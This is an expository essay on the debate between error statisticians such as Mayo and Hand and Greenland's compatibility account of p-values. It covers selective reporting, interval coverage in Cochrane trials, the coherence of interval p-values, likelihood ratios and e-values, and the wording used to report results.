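Greenland gives a third answer, that the interval contains the values with less than 4.3 bits of information against them, given the background assumptions. This explains what the interval is without using an error rate. But it doesn't answer Mayo and Hand's further complaint, that researchers who report only which values are more or less compatible never count any value as refuted. They hold that researchers testing a claim must specify in advance at least some outcomes that won't count in its favour. Researchers who drop all thresholds can always say that a disappointing result is still fairly compatible with their theory. Mayo and Hand accept that compatibility intervals could serve as tests if their users committed to a cutoff.

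### Who can vouch for the error rates?

Error rates are most trustworthy when they come from something the researchers did, such as assigning patients to groups at random. Mayo and Hand give the example of a trial of dexamethasone, a steroid, in hospital patients with Covid who needed oxygen. If the drug made no difference, each patient would have lived or died regardless of which group they were in. Any difference in deaths between the groups would then be due to the random assignment, and the researchers know the probability of each possible assignment because they set it.

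Greenland mostly works on studies without random assignment. In the exchange with Mayo in *Why I am not a “dualist” in the sense of Sander Greenland*, he says that error rates in such studies come from "purely hypothetical" models of the data, which he compares to prior distributions. In the study of antidepressants and autism, for example, mothers were not randomly assigned to take the drugs. An analyst who says that the test wrongly finds an association in only 5 percent of cases is assuming that, after adjustment, the prescriptions were as good as random. If nobody can justify that assumption, it is more honest to report only how well the data fit the model.

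Mayo replies that error statisticians do test their assumptions, and have developed many ways of doing so. One test that she and Hand describe checks whether measurements are independent and come from the same distribution. The analyst lists the measurements in order and marks each step as up (+) or down (−). Eleven measurements might give ++−−++++−−, which has four runs of the same sign. If the assumption holds, n measurements should give (2n − 1)/3 runs on average, with a standard deviation of √((16n − 29)/90). For eleven measurements, that is 7 runs with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Four runs is more than two standard deviations below the average, which suggests that each measurement depends on the one before. Mayo and Hand add that the model needn't be exactly true, as long as the calculated error rates are close to the actual ones.

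This reply works well for assumptions that researchers can check against the data, such as independence or the shape of a distribution. It works much less well for unrecorded differences between mothers. An error statistician could answer that in that case the claim that the drugs cause autism has not passed a severe test, and that researchers should say so. This is nearly as modest as Greenland's position. But Greenland would still report the p-value as a description of fit, while an error statistician would think it had lost most of its value because its error rate is unknown.

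### The best of twenty

The sharpest disagreement is about selective reporting. Suppose a researcher tests 20 supplements that do nothing, in 20 independent studies. Each study has a 95 percent chance of producing a p-value above 0.05, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95^20, or 36 percent, and the chance of at least one p-value at or below 0.05 is 64 percent. If the researcher publishes only the best result, with p = 0.05, readers will think a p-value that low turns up in only one in 20 studies of useless supplements, when a search like this one finds one 64 percent of the time.

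On the unconditional reading, the published p-value still correctly describes this one study, just as the p-value for the most lopsided of 20 coins correctly described that coin. Mayo and Hand call it "not a genuine p-value" because the calculation ignores the selection. They could accept the description as true and still object that it is no longer good evidence of an effect. If only this study had been planned, the claim that the supplement has some effect would have a severity of 0.95. After the search, its severity is only 0.36, the probability that 20 useless supplements would have produced no result as extreme as this one.

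If the researcher discloses the search, the two sides can agree on the arithmetic. An error statistician might use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each supplement would then need a p-value of 0.0025 or lower, and the chance of any false finding would fall to just under 5 percent. A supporter of the compatibility account could include the search in the model and calculate the probability that the smallest of 20 p-values would be 0.05 or lower under the hypothesis that none of the supplements works. That probability is 0.64, so the information against the hypothesis drops from 4.3 bits to 0.6.

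Steven Goodman, a physician and statistician, objected to such corrections. He wrote in 1999 that adjusting a measure of evidence for reasons that have nothing to do with the data "defies scientific sense". The people who took this supplement gained the same amount of weight whether or not the researcher also studied 19 others. Mayo and Hand respond that the search is directly relevant to the data, because it changes what the method could have detected. They also say that the problem is selective reporting, not the number of tests. If the researcher published all 20 results, readers could see that one p-value of 0.05 is about what chance would produce. Greenland, in his exchange with Mayo, blames the trouble partly on an obsession with testing. He prefers better methods of estimation to corrections for multiple tests.

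Mayo and Hand give the example of Scott Harkonen, the chief executive of the drug company InterMune, who issued a press release saying that a drug helped patients with a fatal lung disease live longer. The trial had missed its main goal and ten secondary ones. The survival benefit appeared in a subgroup that Harkonen had found by searching the data after the results were known, and the press release didn't mention this. A court found him guilty of wire fraud. In a later appeal, his side argued that the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement had undermined the statistical theory behind the conviction. Mayo and Hand fear that abandoning thresholds would make this defence easier.

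Selection is probably common. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* cites a comparison of ordinary psychology articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary articles but only 44 percent of the Registered Reports. Part of the gap could come from researchers using Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, but selective reporting is an obvious explanation for much of it.

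Researchers can also select analyses for their large p-values. Greenland (2026), in *Reforming Statistics*, calls this "null hacking" and returns to the study of antidepressants and autism as an example. One adjusted analysis found a 59 percent higher rate of autism, with a 95 percent interval from 17 to 117 percent higher. The study's conclusion of no association was based on a different method of adjustment, which gave almost the same estimate but a wider interval. There may have been good reasons to prefer the second method, so the numbers alone don't show that anyone chose it for its p-value. But rules that control only Type I errors don't guard against this kind of selection, because choosing the largest p-value makes those errors rarer while making it more likely that a real harm will go unnoticed.

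The error statisticians have the stronger argument on selection, because a reader who doesn't know about the search can't tell whether a p-value of 0.05 came from one planned study or was the smallest of 20. But their remedy also depends on disclosure. Mayo and Hand concede that some searches are so complicated that nobody can work out the correct p-value.

### Intervals from 23,551 trials

Selection can distort an error rate even when no results are hidden, because readers pay more attention to significant results. Van Zwet, Gelman, Greenland, Goodman and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of this effect in medicine in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*. They used the main effectiveness result from each of 23,551 randomised trials in the Cochrane Database, a large collection of reviews of medical evidence.

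The true effects in these trials are unknown, so the team used a statistical model to estimate how often the usual 95 percent interval contains them. Each trial's z-value is its estimated effect divided by the standard error. If the estimates are unbiased and follow a bell curve, z is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The team fitted a mixture of four bell curves, all centred on zero, to the z-values and subtracted the noise to estimate how the true effects were distributed. They then simulated a million trials from this distribution and checked how often the interval contained the true effect.

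| p-value | Share of trials | Intervals containing the true effect | Estimates in the right direction | Identical repeat gives p ≤ 0.05 in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 71% | 97% | 71% | 13% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 10% | 90% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 3% | 87% | 98% | 48% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 4% | 87% | 99% | 58% |
| 0.001 or below | 11% | 89% | 100% | 86% |

For p-values between 0.001 and 0.05, the 95 percent intervals contained the true effect about 90 percent of the time, so they missed it about twice as often as they should have. Half of the trials with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 also overestimated the effect by at least 56 percent.

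The cause is low power. Researchers usually plan trials to have 80 or 90 percent power against the effect they hope for, but van Zwet and colleagues estimated that the median power against the true effect was only 13 percent. Suppose the true effect is one standard error. A trial then has about a 17 percent chance of a significant result, and nearly all significant results have z above 1.96. The 95 percent interval contains the true effect only if z is between −0.96 and 2.96, and only 84 percent of the significant results are in that range. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020), by van Zwet and Cator, proves more generally that if the power is 50 percent or less, intervals from significant results contain the true value less often than their stated rate.

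Unpublished trials don't seem to explain much of this. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalysed the Cochrane data and found no pile-up of results around the 0.05 threshold, unlike in the medical literature database MEDLINE. It also found that most of the trials had low power.

An error statistician can point out that, across all the trials in the table, significant or not, about 95 percent of the intervals contained the true effect, as intended. The rate fell only after someone sorted the trials by p-value. In *‘Low power’ and an all too standard error* (2026), Mayo writes that if researchers report only significant results, the original error rates no longer apply to tests or to intervals. She also blames the talk of exaggerated effects on people who treat the observed result as an estimate of the true effect and ignore its standard error.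 A significant result justifies only a claim that the effect is larger than some value well below the one observed. This argument deals with the inflated estimates better than with the intervals, which take the standard error into account and were still wrong too often.

Supporters of the compatibility account can argue that "95 percent confidence" overstates how often the intervals readers see contain the true effect, because most of those intervals have already been selected. "Compatibility" implies no such rate, and the interval still correctly lists the values with p-values above 0.05. But readers can't learn from the new name that an interval from a significant result is more likely to miss the true effect, or how much more likely. Van Zwet and colleagues could work that out only by studying error rates. Their model also assumes unbiased estimates, an assumption that matters to Greenland.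 Where trials have flaws in their design or conduct, the intervals could contain the true effect even less often than the model estimates.

Gelman, in *understanding p values* (2024), treats the two readings of a p-value as different averages, both valid. The usual reading assumes the effect is zero and averages over the data that could have occurred. The other also averages over the effects that similar trials have typically had. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) explains that, with an estimate of those effects, an analyst can construct an interval that contains the true value 95 percent of the time for the observed z-value.

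Mayo and Hand reject the related step of judging a hypothesis by the share of true hypotheses in the group it came from. They argue that nobody can say which group is the right one, and that the share describes the group rather than the hypothesis. Van Zwet and colleagues partly accept this argument. Their figures apply to a new trial only if there is no reason to expect it to differ from a typical Cochrane trial, and they note that researchers always know something that sets their trial apart, such as the disease, the treatment or the sponsor.

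## Whether p-values can measure evidence

Fisher treated a small p-value as evidence against a hypothesis. Greenland does too, but he denies that a large p-value is evidence for the hypothesis. Some statisticians think p-values can't measure evidence in either direction. They argue that certain p-values rank hypotheses in an illogical order, and that data can count against one hypothesis only by fitting another better. Statistics has also long lacked an agreed definition of evidence. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) warns that different analysts therefore measure and interpret it in different ways.

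### A broader hypothesis with a smaller p-value

Every bear is a mammal, so evidence that an animal is not a mammal must count at least as strongly against its being a bear. Statisticians call this requirement coherence. Greenland calls the version for p-values subset coherence, which requires that the p-value for a narrow hypothesis never be higher than the p-value for a broader one that contains it.

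Schervish (1996), in *P Values*, showed that standard p-values break this rule. The coin that landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses is an example. The hypothesis that the coin is fair has a two-sided p-value of 0.057. The hypothesis that it isn't biased towards heads is broader, because it also covers coins that favour tails. But its usual p-value is the one-sided 0.028, as if the data fitted the broader hypothesis worse. Schervish mentions an American court case, *E.E.O.C. v. Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond*, in which an expert had to explain to the judge why the right p-value was the one-sided 0.037 and not the two-sided 0.074.

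Some statisticians reply that one-sided hypotheses and single values are different kinds of thing and shouldn't be compared. Schervish therefore looked at intervals, which are almost single values when very short and almost one-sided hypotheses when very long. In his example, a single measurement of 2.18 comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean μ.

| Hypothesis about μ | p-value for the lower limit | p-value for the upper limit | p-value for the interval |
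|---|---|---|---|
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0074 | 0.0930 | 0.0502 |
| Between −0.82 and 0.52 | 0.0027 | 0.0969 | 0.0498 |

The interval in the bottom row contains the other one but has the lower p-value. A researcher with a cutoff of 0.05 would reject the claim that μ is between −0.82 and 0.52 but not the claim that it is between −0.5 and 0.5. In *p-values are inconsistent*, Cook compares this to accepting that you have found a bear while doubting that you have found a mammal.

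The interval p-values come from the uniformly most powerful unbiased (UMPU) test, the recommended test for this problem in Neyman-Pearson theory. The test rejects the hypothesis when the measurement is too far from the middle of the interval. For the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the middle is 0, so the observed distance is 2.18. If μ is at the upper limit of 0.5, the probability of a measurement above 2.18 is 0.0465 and the probability of one below −2.18 is 0.0037. The interval's p-value is their sum, 0.0502. The first probability is half the two-sided p-value for μ = 0.5, and the second is half the two-sided p-value for μ = −0.5. The interval's p-value is therefore the mean of the two limits' p-values whenever the measurement is outside the interval.

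This averaging causes the problem. Moving the lower limit from −0.5 to −0.82 adds values that fit the data very badly, and the mean drops to 0.0478. Moving the upper limit from 0.5 to 0.52 adds values that fit slightly better, but the mean rises only to 0.0498. Schervish proved that the same thing can happen with any interval that lies entirely below the measurement. The p-value changes smoothly as the limits move, so one can always move the lower limit down and then move the upper limit up just enough to undo part of the drop.

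Schervish also considered whether these numbers could be explained as a penalty on hypotheses that include values far from the data. Under that interpretation, a low p-value would show only that part of the hypothesis fits badly, and for some distributions the p-value applies no such penalty. The scale also seems to change with the type of hypothesis. If the measurement is 2.7, "μ is 0.9" has a p-value of 0.072 and "μ is at most 1" has a p-value of 0.045. The second claim includes the first, so the data must support it at least as well, and 0.045 would have to mean at least as much support as 0.072. Schervish concluded that p-values don't measure support for hypotheses or evidence in their favour.

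### Decision and divergence p-values

Greenland accepts the proof but thinks it discredits only one kind of p-value. Most textbooks don't distinguish the Neyman-Pearson definition from the older one based on distance because the two usually give the same number, but they differ for interval hypotheses.

A decision p-value starts from a test. For each error rate α, let R(α) be the set of results that would make the test reject H. If the researcher observes the result y, then

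p = the smallest α for which y is in R(α)

In the UMPU test, these sets are chosen for their long-run performance. The probability of rejecting H must be at most α if H is true and at least α if it is false. Among the tests that meet both conditions, the UMPU test has the highest power against every alternative. These conditions don't ensure that p-values for different hypotheses are consistent with each other when calculated from the same data.

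A divergence p-value starts from a measure of the distance between the data and the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher has n measurements with average x̄ and standard deviation σ. For the hypothesis that μ equals a single value m, the squared distance in standard errors and its p-value are

d(m) = n(x̄ − m)² / σ²

p(m) = P(D ≥ d(m), if μ = m)

where D is the distance that a new set of data would have. If H covers a range of values, Greenland measures the distance to the nearest of them:

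d(H) = the smallest d(m) for any m in H

p(H) = the largest p(m) for any m in H

In Schervish's example, the nearest values are 0.5 and 0.52, so the p-values are 0.093 for the narrow interval and 0.097 for the wide one. The wide interval now fits slightly better, as it should. With this definition, a hypothesis can never fit worse than a narrower one it contains, because adding values to a hypothesis can't lower its largest p-value.

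The same rule works for the coin. A fair coin fits 60 heads better than any coin that favours tails, so "fair" and "not biased towards heads" both have a p-value of 0.057. An analyst who cares only about too many heads could measure distance in that direction alone, which would give both a p-value of 0.028. The broader hypothesis gets a lower p-value than the narrower one only if the analyst counts both directions for "fair" and one direction for "not biased towards heads".

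Schervish had considered taking the largest p-value in the interval, but he called this answer "simple-minded". His objection was that every interval containing the measurement would get a p-value of 1. Greenland wants exactly this result, because a measurement inside the range that a hypothesis allows does not conflict with it. The two definitions give these p-values for the hypothesis that μ is between −1 and 1:

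| Measurement | Decision p-value | Divergence p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.046 |

A measurement of 1 matches a value that the hypothesis allows, but its decision p-value is only 0.52, which makes little sense as a description of fit. However, Schervish was right that the divergence p-value would be a poor measure of support. If the measurement is 0, "μ is at most 0" and "μ is at least 0" both get a divergence p-value of 1, although they can't both be true unless μ is exactly 0. This is acceptable for a measure of compatibility, because the same data can fit rival hypotheses equally well.

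The compatibility account usually changes only how researchers describe a p-value, but here it changes the number itself. For the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, someone who follows Neyman-Pearson theory would report 0.0502 (4.3 bits), and Greenland would report 0.093 (3.4 bits). The difference matters to anyone testing whether an effect falls within a range, such as whether a drug changes blood pressure by less than 2 points.

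### The price of coherence

Using divergence p-values reduces a test's power somewhat. In Greenland's example, a test with a cutoff of 0.05 and 80 percent power could drop to 71 percent power if the researcher switched to the divergence p-value and kept the cutoff. When the measurement is outside the interval, the divergence p-value is the larger of the two limits' p-values, and the decision p-value is their mean. The divergence p-value can therefore be up to twice as large as the decision p-value, so it falls below the cutoff less often.

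False rejections also become rarer. For the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, a researcher who rejects when the divergence p-value is 0.05 or less will wrongly reject in at most 2.7 percent of studies. A cutoff of 0.10 raises the rate to 5.4 percent and recovers the lost power. Much of the loss of power therefore comes from applying a cutoff meant for one kind of p-value to the other.

A factor of two in the p-value is one bit of information, or one coin toss, so the two definitions differ by at most that much when the measurement is outside the interval. Greenland thinks the decision p-value's gain in information is too small to justify the loss of coherence. That view is reasonable if the researcher only wants to describe the data. A company that must decide which drugs to develop may disagree, because a fall in power from 80 to 71 percent means missing nine more of every hundred drugs that work.

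The one-bit limit doesn't apply to every hypothesis. To show that two drugs are equivalent, researchers test the hypothesis that their effects differ by at least some margin, and hope to reject it. Suppose the margin is 1 and the estimated difference has a standard error of 1. Even an estimate of exactly 0 is only one standard error from a difference that the hypothesis allows, so the divergence p-value can't be lower than 0.32. Greenland thinks this correctly shows that the study is too imprecise to establish equivalence.

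The most powerful test can still reject the hypothesis. With α = 0.05, it does so whenever the estimate is within about 0.10 of zero, which counts as a finding of equivalence. If the true difference is 1, this happens in 5 percent of studies, which is the intended error rate. But if the drugs are identical, it happens in only about 8 percent of studies, so the result is hardly better evidence of equivalence than no study. An estimate of exactly 0 would have a decision p-value of 0. The decision p-value is clearly the worse guide to the strength of the evidence here.

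Measuring distance does not guarantee coherence either. Suppose again that two scales weigh the same bag of flour and read 98.5 and 101.5 grams. The hypothesis that the bag weighs 100 grams has a p-value of 0.11. A broader hypothesis is that both scales are weighing a bag of some unknown weight. The best-fitting weight is 100 grams, so the distance from the data is the same. But the usual calculation, which goes back to Fisher, accounts for the analyst choosing the weight to fit the readings. This lowers the p-value to 0.034, so the broader hypothesis again looks worse.

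Greenland lists Fisher's correction among the common ways to choose a reference distribution. An analyst could restore coherence by taking the largest p-value across all weights, 0.11, but this is three times the corrected value, a difference of 1.6 bits. The difference can be larger in models with more unknown quantities, so analysts of complicated models still have to choose between a coherent p-value and one that allows for the fitting.

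Other measures of evidence have similar problems. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) compares several of them against 21 criteria, including coherence, from different schools of statistics. Bayes factors can also be incoherent. The generalised likelihood ratio, which compares the best-fitting value outside the hypothesis with the best-fitting value inside it, is coherent for the same reason as Greenland's p-value.

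Chugg and colleagues focus mainly on e-values. An e-value is the payout on a one-dollar bet against a hypothesis, on terms that give the bettor no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. A large payout counts against the hypothesis. One general method of designing such bets produces coherent e-values. Another method, for testing a broad hypothesis against a specific alternative, produces e-values that are always at least as large, and sometimes larger, but they aren't coherent. As with p-values, the analyst gives up some sensitivity to get a consistent ranking.

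### Evidence relative to an alternative

Some statisticians would reject p-values as measures of evidence even if all p-values were coherent. A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall argued that data can be evidence only for one hypothesis over another. They measured the strength of that evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. For two specific hypotheses, this ratio equals the Bayes factor and requires no prior.

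Vos (2023), a comment on Greenland's paper, uses two lotteries to show why the comparison matters. North Carolina's Pick-4 lottery draws four digits from 0 to 9, and an imaginary lottery A draws four digits from 0 to 7. Someone reports that the digits in one draw added up to 28, and we want to know which lottery it came from. In the North Carolina lottery, 495 of the 10,000 possible draws add up to 28 or more, so the p-value is 0.0495. By the usual threshold, we would reject the North Carolina lottery.

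But only one of lottery A's 4,096 possible draws, four sevens, adds up to 28, so the probability of that total is 0.00024. In the North Carolina lottery, it is 0.0165, about 68 times as high. If these are the only two possibilities, the draw is strong evidence for the North Carolina lottery, although the p-value for that lottery is below 0.05. Comparing the p-values for both lotteries would also favor the North Carolina lottery, but a researcher who calculated only one p-value would be misled.

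The strength of the evidence can also change completely with the alternative while the p-value stays the same. For the 60 heads in 100 tosses, with p = 0.057 for a fair coin, some of the likelihood ratios are:

| Alternative to a fair coin | Probability of 60 heads, relative to a fair coin |
|---|---|
| Lands heads 55 percent of the time | 4.5 times as high |
| Lands heads 60 percent of the time | 7.5 times as high |
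| Lands heads 70 percent of the time | 0.8 times as high |
| Lands heads 80 percent of the time | 0.0002 times as high |

The 60 heads favour a fair coin over the coin in the last row by about 4,700 to 1. In *Why p-values should be interpreted as p-values*, Lakens (2021) cites Royall when rejecting a proposal to treat p-values as continuous measures of evidence.

Likelihood ratios also explain why the same p-value can mean different things in small and large studies. The three studies from the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox all had p = 0.05 for an average of zero. If the only alternative is an average of 0.2, the data favour it by 2.8 to 1 with 10 measurements and by 6.8 to 1 with 100. With 10,000 measurements, they favour zero by about 10^70 to 1. So the conflict with the p-value doesn't depend on having a prior. Chugg and colleagues quote Steven Goodman and Royall, who wrote in 1988 that the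 likelihood ratio "has the same meaning in trials of different designs and sizes".

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the stopping plan either. The coin's seven heads in eight tosses had two different p-values, depending on when the tosser had planned to stop. Under either plan, the sequence is 10.7 times as probable with a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time as with a fair one. Likelihood supporters consider this an advantage because the coin behaved the same way whatever the tosser intended, while error statisticians consider it a fault because the plan affects how often the method misleads.

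Greenland replies that researchers often have only one hypothesis to examine. He quotes David Cox, who wrote that early in building a model the null hypothesis may be the only part that anyone has stated, so there is nothing to compare it with. Greenland also cites problems with many unknown quantities in which methods based only on likelihood perform badly in the long run, although valid p-values are available. He accepts likelihood ratios as one summary of the evidence among several.

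### One draw from the middle

Lavine argues in *P-values don’t measure evidence* (2024) that misunderstanding evidence has contributed to the replication crisis, in which many published findings have failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the work. In *Comments on Divergence vs. Decision P‐values* (2023), he welcomed Greenland's distinction between p-values that describe data and p-values that declare significance, but disputed the claim that anyone can measure evidence against a hypothesis without considering alternatives.

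A p-value can depend heavily on how we measure a result's departure from the model. In one example, the model seldom produces numbers near the middle of its range. A draw of 0.5 had a p-value of 1 when departure was measured by distance from the average, but only 0.08 when it was measured by how probable the model makes each result.

Greenland based the second measure on likelihood:

D = −2 ln f(x)

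where f(x) is the model's density at x, the probability per unit of length. If the model spreads its 8 percent evenly over the numbers from 0.1 to 0.9, the density is 0.08/0.8 = 0.1 there, compared with 0.92/0.2 = 4.6 at the two ends. All the numbers in the middle therefore tie for the greatest distance, and their total probability is the p-value. Greenland agreed that 0.08 is the better description, and added that it amounts to only 3.6 bits.

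A likelihood supporter would instead compare the model with an alternative, such as one in which every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The density at 0.5 under that alternative is 1, so the draw favours it over the model by 10 to 1.

Lavine's next example is harder for Greenland to answer. Lavine transforms the numbers in a way that changes the shape of the model but leaves 0.5 where it was. The likelihood-based p-value for a draw of 0.5 then goes from 0.08 to 1. Simply replacing each number with its percentile in the model has the same effect. All percentiles are equally likely if the model is right, so none has a low density and the p-value is always 1. The likelihood ratio is still 10 to 1, because the transformation multiplies both densities by the same factor.

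Greenland thinks 0.08 and 1 are both reasonable, because the models have very different shapes. This argument is convincing if a p-value only describes where a result falls on the scale the analyst chose, but much less so if a p-value measures evidence. Anyone who knows the original number also knows its percentile, so changing the scale shouldn't remove the evidence.

These examples, and a comment by the statistician Kenneth Rice, led Greenland to qualify his position. He had sometimes written that p-values need no alternative, and he now called this "a mistake, one which I have fallen prey to at times". The choice of test statistic should depend on which departures from the model the analyst wants to detect. One of his examples is a test for a trend. Suppose 200 people take a low dose of a drug, 200 a medium dose and 200 a high dose, and 20, 40 and 20 of them fall ill. A test for a straight-line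 trend gives p = 1, while Pearson's chi-squared test, which tests for any difference between the groups, gives p = 0.003.

Greenland also conceded that a single number can describe only one aspect of how well a model fits, and that most studies need several such numbers. Making a test more sensitive to one kind of departure makes it less sensitive to others. He wrote that a p-value is only one piece of the evidence, and often a minor one.

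### Alternatives that nobody believes

Greenland can concede this and still partly disagree with the likelihood supporters, because a likelihood ratio requires more detail about the alternative hypothesis than a P-value does. An analyst who tests for a trend has to decide to look for trends, but doesn't have to say how steep the trend would be or how probable each result would be given that trend. The alternatives that worry Greenland most, such as fraud or a mistake in handling the data, are often too vague for anyone to supply the details a likelihood ratio needs.

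Chugg and colleagues describe a test that falls between the two positions. To check whether standard random number generators produce bits that behave like fair coin tosses, Boris Ryabko and Viktor Monarev tried to compress the output with ordinary file-compression software. Most random strings can't be made much shorter, because there are too few short files to represent them all. If the bits behave like fair coin tosses, the probability of saving k bits or more is at most 1/2^k. A string that the software shortens by 20 bits therefore has a p-value of less than one in a million, or an S-value of at least 20 bits. Ryabko and Monarev were able to compress the output substantially.

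The number of bits saved is also the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, because any compression method implies a probability for each string. But nobody believes that the generator works according to those probabilities. Chugg and colleagues conclude that the result is evidence against randomness without being evidence for the alternative hypothesis used in the likelihood ratio. This contradicts Royall's view that evidence against one hypothesis has to be evidence for another.

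The alternative still affects what the test can detect. Compression software looks for patterns such as repeated sequences, so it would not detect that a string was made of the binary digits of π. Chugg and colleagues note that every e-value has an implicit alternative of this kind. The same applies to p-values in practice, since each test statistic is sensitive to some departures from the model and not to others. A small p-value can be evidence against a model, but the strength of that evidence depends on the test statistic the analyst chose, and p-values based on different statistics may not be comparable.

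Vos adds the condition that every draw must have been equally likely. Compared with lottery A, the draw of 28 ranks highest of all 4,096 possible draws, even if somebody picked the balls by hand. But its probability is 1 in 4,096 only if every draw was equally likely. Without that condition, the high rank is no reason to call the result unlikely, because someone who wanted the highest total would have chosen four sevens every time.

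On the unconditional reading of p-values, the rank remains correct when the background assumptions fail, but it may no longer be evidence of anything. Greenland makes a similar point about particle physics. He thinks the crucial evidence there includes the records of how physicists checked and calibrated their equipment, which give readers a reason to trust the assumptions behind the p-value.

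## Whether "compatibility" clarifies or only relabels

For a hypothesis about a single value, such as "the drug has no effect on the risk", the compatibility account changes neither the calculation nor its result. In the side-effect study, the p-value for no effect is 0.048 and the interval runs from 0.40 to 1.00, whatever anyone calls them. Critics therefore suspect that only the words are new, and that readers will misread the new words as they misread the old ones. Researchers could report the same study in any of these vocabularies:

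| Vocabulary | A report of the side-effect study | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | The reduction in risk was statistically significant. | The reduction is large or certain. |
| Confidence | The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.40 to 1.00. | The true ratio has a 95 percent probability of being in this range. |
| Uncertainty | The 95 percent uncertainty interval is 0.40 to 1.00. | The range allows for everything that could have gone wrong. |
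| Evidence | There was moderate evidence that the drug lowers the risk. | The drug probably lowers the risk. |
| Compatibility | Given the assumptions, ratios from 0.40 to 1.00 are the most compatible with the data. | Those ratios are plausible, and the data rule out all others. |

Some teachers already use the new name with the old meaning. *Accounting for uncertainty in a statistical estimate*, a chapter of a university textbook, says that every value in a compatibility interval is compatible with the sample, then adds in the next line, "We are 95% confident that the true population parameter is captured". *Compatibility Intervals*, a course text, treats the term as a synonym for "confidence interval". It gives the example of a survey result of 72 percent with a margin of error of 2.4 points, and says the true figure is likely to be within that margin.

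Experienced statisticians can also confuse compatibility with plausibility. Oregon State University (2019) circulated sample wordings for researchers who wanted to avoid "statistical significance". In one, by the biostatistician Frank Harrell, a treatment lowers blood pressure by 4 points, with a compatibility interval from a 13-point fall to a 5-point rise. Harrell describes this as "a wide range of plausible true treatment effects". But whether a 13-point fall is plausible depends on what doctors know about such treatments, which the interval does not reflect.

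### Uncertainty or compatibility

Gelman and Greenland agree that "confidence interval" is a bad name but disagree about its replacement. In 2019 the medical journal *BMJ* printed their arguments side by side in *Are confidence intervals better termed "uncertainty intervals"?*

Gelman prefers "uncertainty interval", partly because people misread confidence intervals as statements of probability. He had recently reviewed a popular science book that defined the term incorrectly. The old name is also awkward because researchers should have less confidence when a confidence interval is wide, while "uncertainty" increases with the interval's width. Uncertainty about an estimate also carries over into any forecast based on it, so one word can serve for both. Finally, he thinks that expressing uncertainty is the most legitimate reason to calculate an interval.

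Greenland replies that an ordinary interval leaves out most of the uncertainty, because it allows for random error but not for biased selection of patients, faulty measurements, unrecorded differences between the groups or corrupted data. He therefore describes calling it an uncertainty interval as "uncertainty laundering", a phrase he took from Gelman's own earlier writing.

Suppose someone weighs a bag of flour 100 times on a scale whose random errors have a standard deviation of 1 gram. The average reading is 100 grams, and the 95 percent interval is 99.8 to 100.2 grams. The manufacturer then explains that each scale also reads too high or too low by a constant amount, which varies from scale to scale with a standard deviation of 3 grams. Including this error widens the interval to 94.1 to 105.9 grams, and only this wider interval deserves the name "uncertainty interval".

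Gelman could accept this, because he wants analysts to use whatever method best captures the uncertainty. He thinks a classical interval with a new label is reasonable in some cases, and would use Bayesian or machine-learning methods in others. The name he prefers describes what an interval should achieve, but Greenland needs a name for the intervals researchers publish. In most observational studies, nobody can supply a figure like the manufacturer's 3 grams.

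The flour example also shows a problem with Greenland's term. If we call 99.8 to 100.2 grams the compatibility interval, readers may think that a weight of 103 grams is incompatible with the readings. But 103 grams would fit them perfectly if the scale read 3 grams too low. Both "compatibility" and "uncertainty" are accurate only if we add the condition that the scale has no constant error. Greenland's term has the advantage of implying less when an author omits that condition.

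In the *BMJ*, Greenland described every value in a 95 percent interval as "highly compatible" with the data, meaning only that its p-value is above 0.05. This was a poor choice of words. In the side-effect study, a risk ratio of 0.99 has a p-value of 0.053, or 4.2 bits of information against it, and few people would call that highly compatible.

### The language of evidence

In an ecology journal, Muff, Nilsen, O'Hara and Nater proposed a different vocabulary. Researchers would grade each p-value on a scale from "little or no evidence" (above 0.1) through weak, moderate and strong to very strong evidence (below 0.001). One aim was to get more results with large p-values into print. Results described as "weak evidence" are easier to publish than results described as "not significant", and reviews of many studies are biased if those with large p-values are missing.

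In *Rewriting results in the language of compatibility* (2022), Amrhein and Greenland welcomed this aim but objected to the word "evidence". They feared that readers told the data contain no evidence about an association would conclude that no association exists. They also rejected the phrase "strong evidence for" an effect, because a p-value measures only information against a hypothesis. They preferred to describe effect sizes as more or less compatible with the data.

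Suppose a smaller study of the same side effect also estimated a risk ratio of 0.63, but with a standard error twice as large. The p-value for no effect would be 0.32, which is "little or no evidence" on Muff and colleagues' scale. The compatibility interval would run from 0.25 to 1.58, so the drug might cut the risk by three quarters or raise it by more than half. The interval makes the second description much more useful, but an author could add it to either wording.

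Amrhein and Greenland conceded that the evidence language would do "more good than harm", partly because p-values usually correspond closely to likelihood ratios. If the estimate follows a bell curve and is z standard errors from the hypothesis, the best-fitting value makes the data exp(z²/2) times as probable as the hypothesis does. In the side-effect study, z is 1.97, so the best-fitting risk ratio, 0.63, makes the data about 7 times as probable as no effect does.

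This reason is weaker than it looks, because the best-fitting value is the alternative most favourable to rejecting the hypothesis. The three studies in the Jeffreys-Lindley example all have a maximum likelihood ratio of 6.8 and would get the same verbal grade, although the largest one made the hypothesis more probable under the wider prior. Hartig and Barraquand objected to the grades for the general reason given in their title, *The evidence contained in the P-value is context dependent* (2022). Lakens, citing Royall, rejected the same proposal. Muff and colleagues answered both letters in *Joint reply to 'Rewriting results in the language of compatibility'* (2022).

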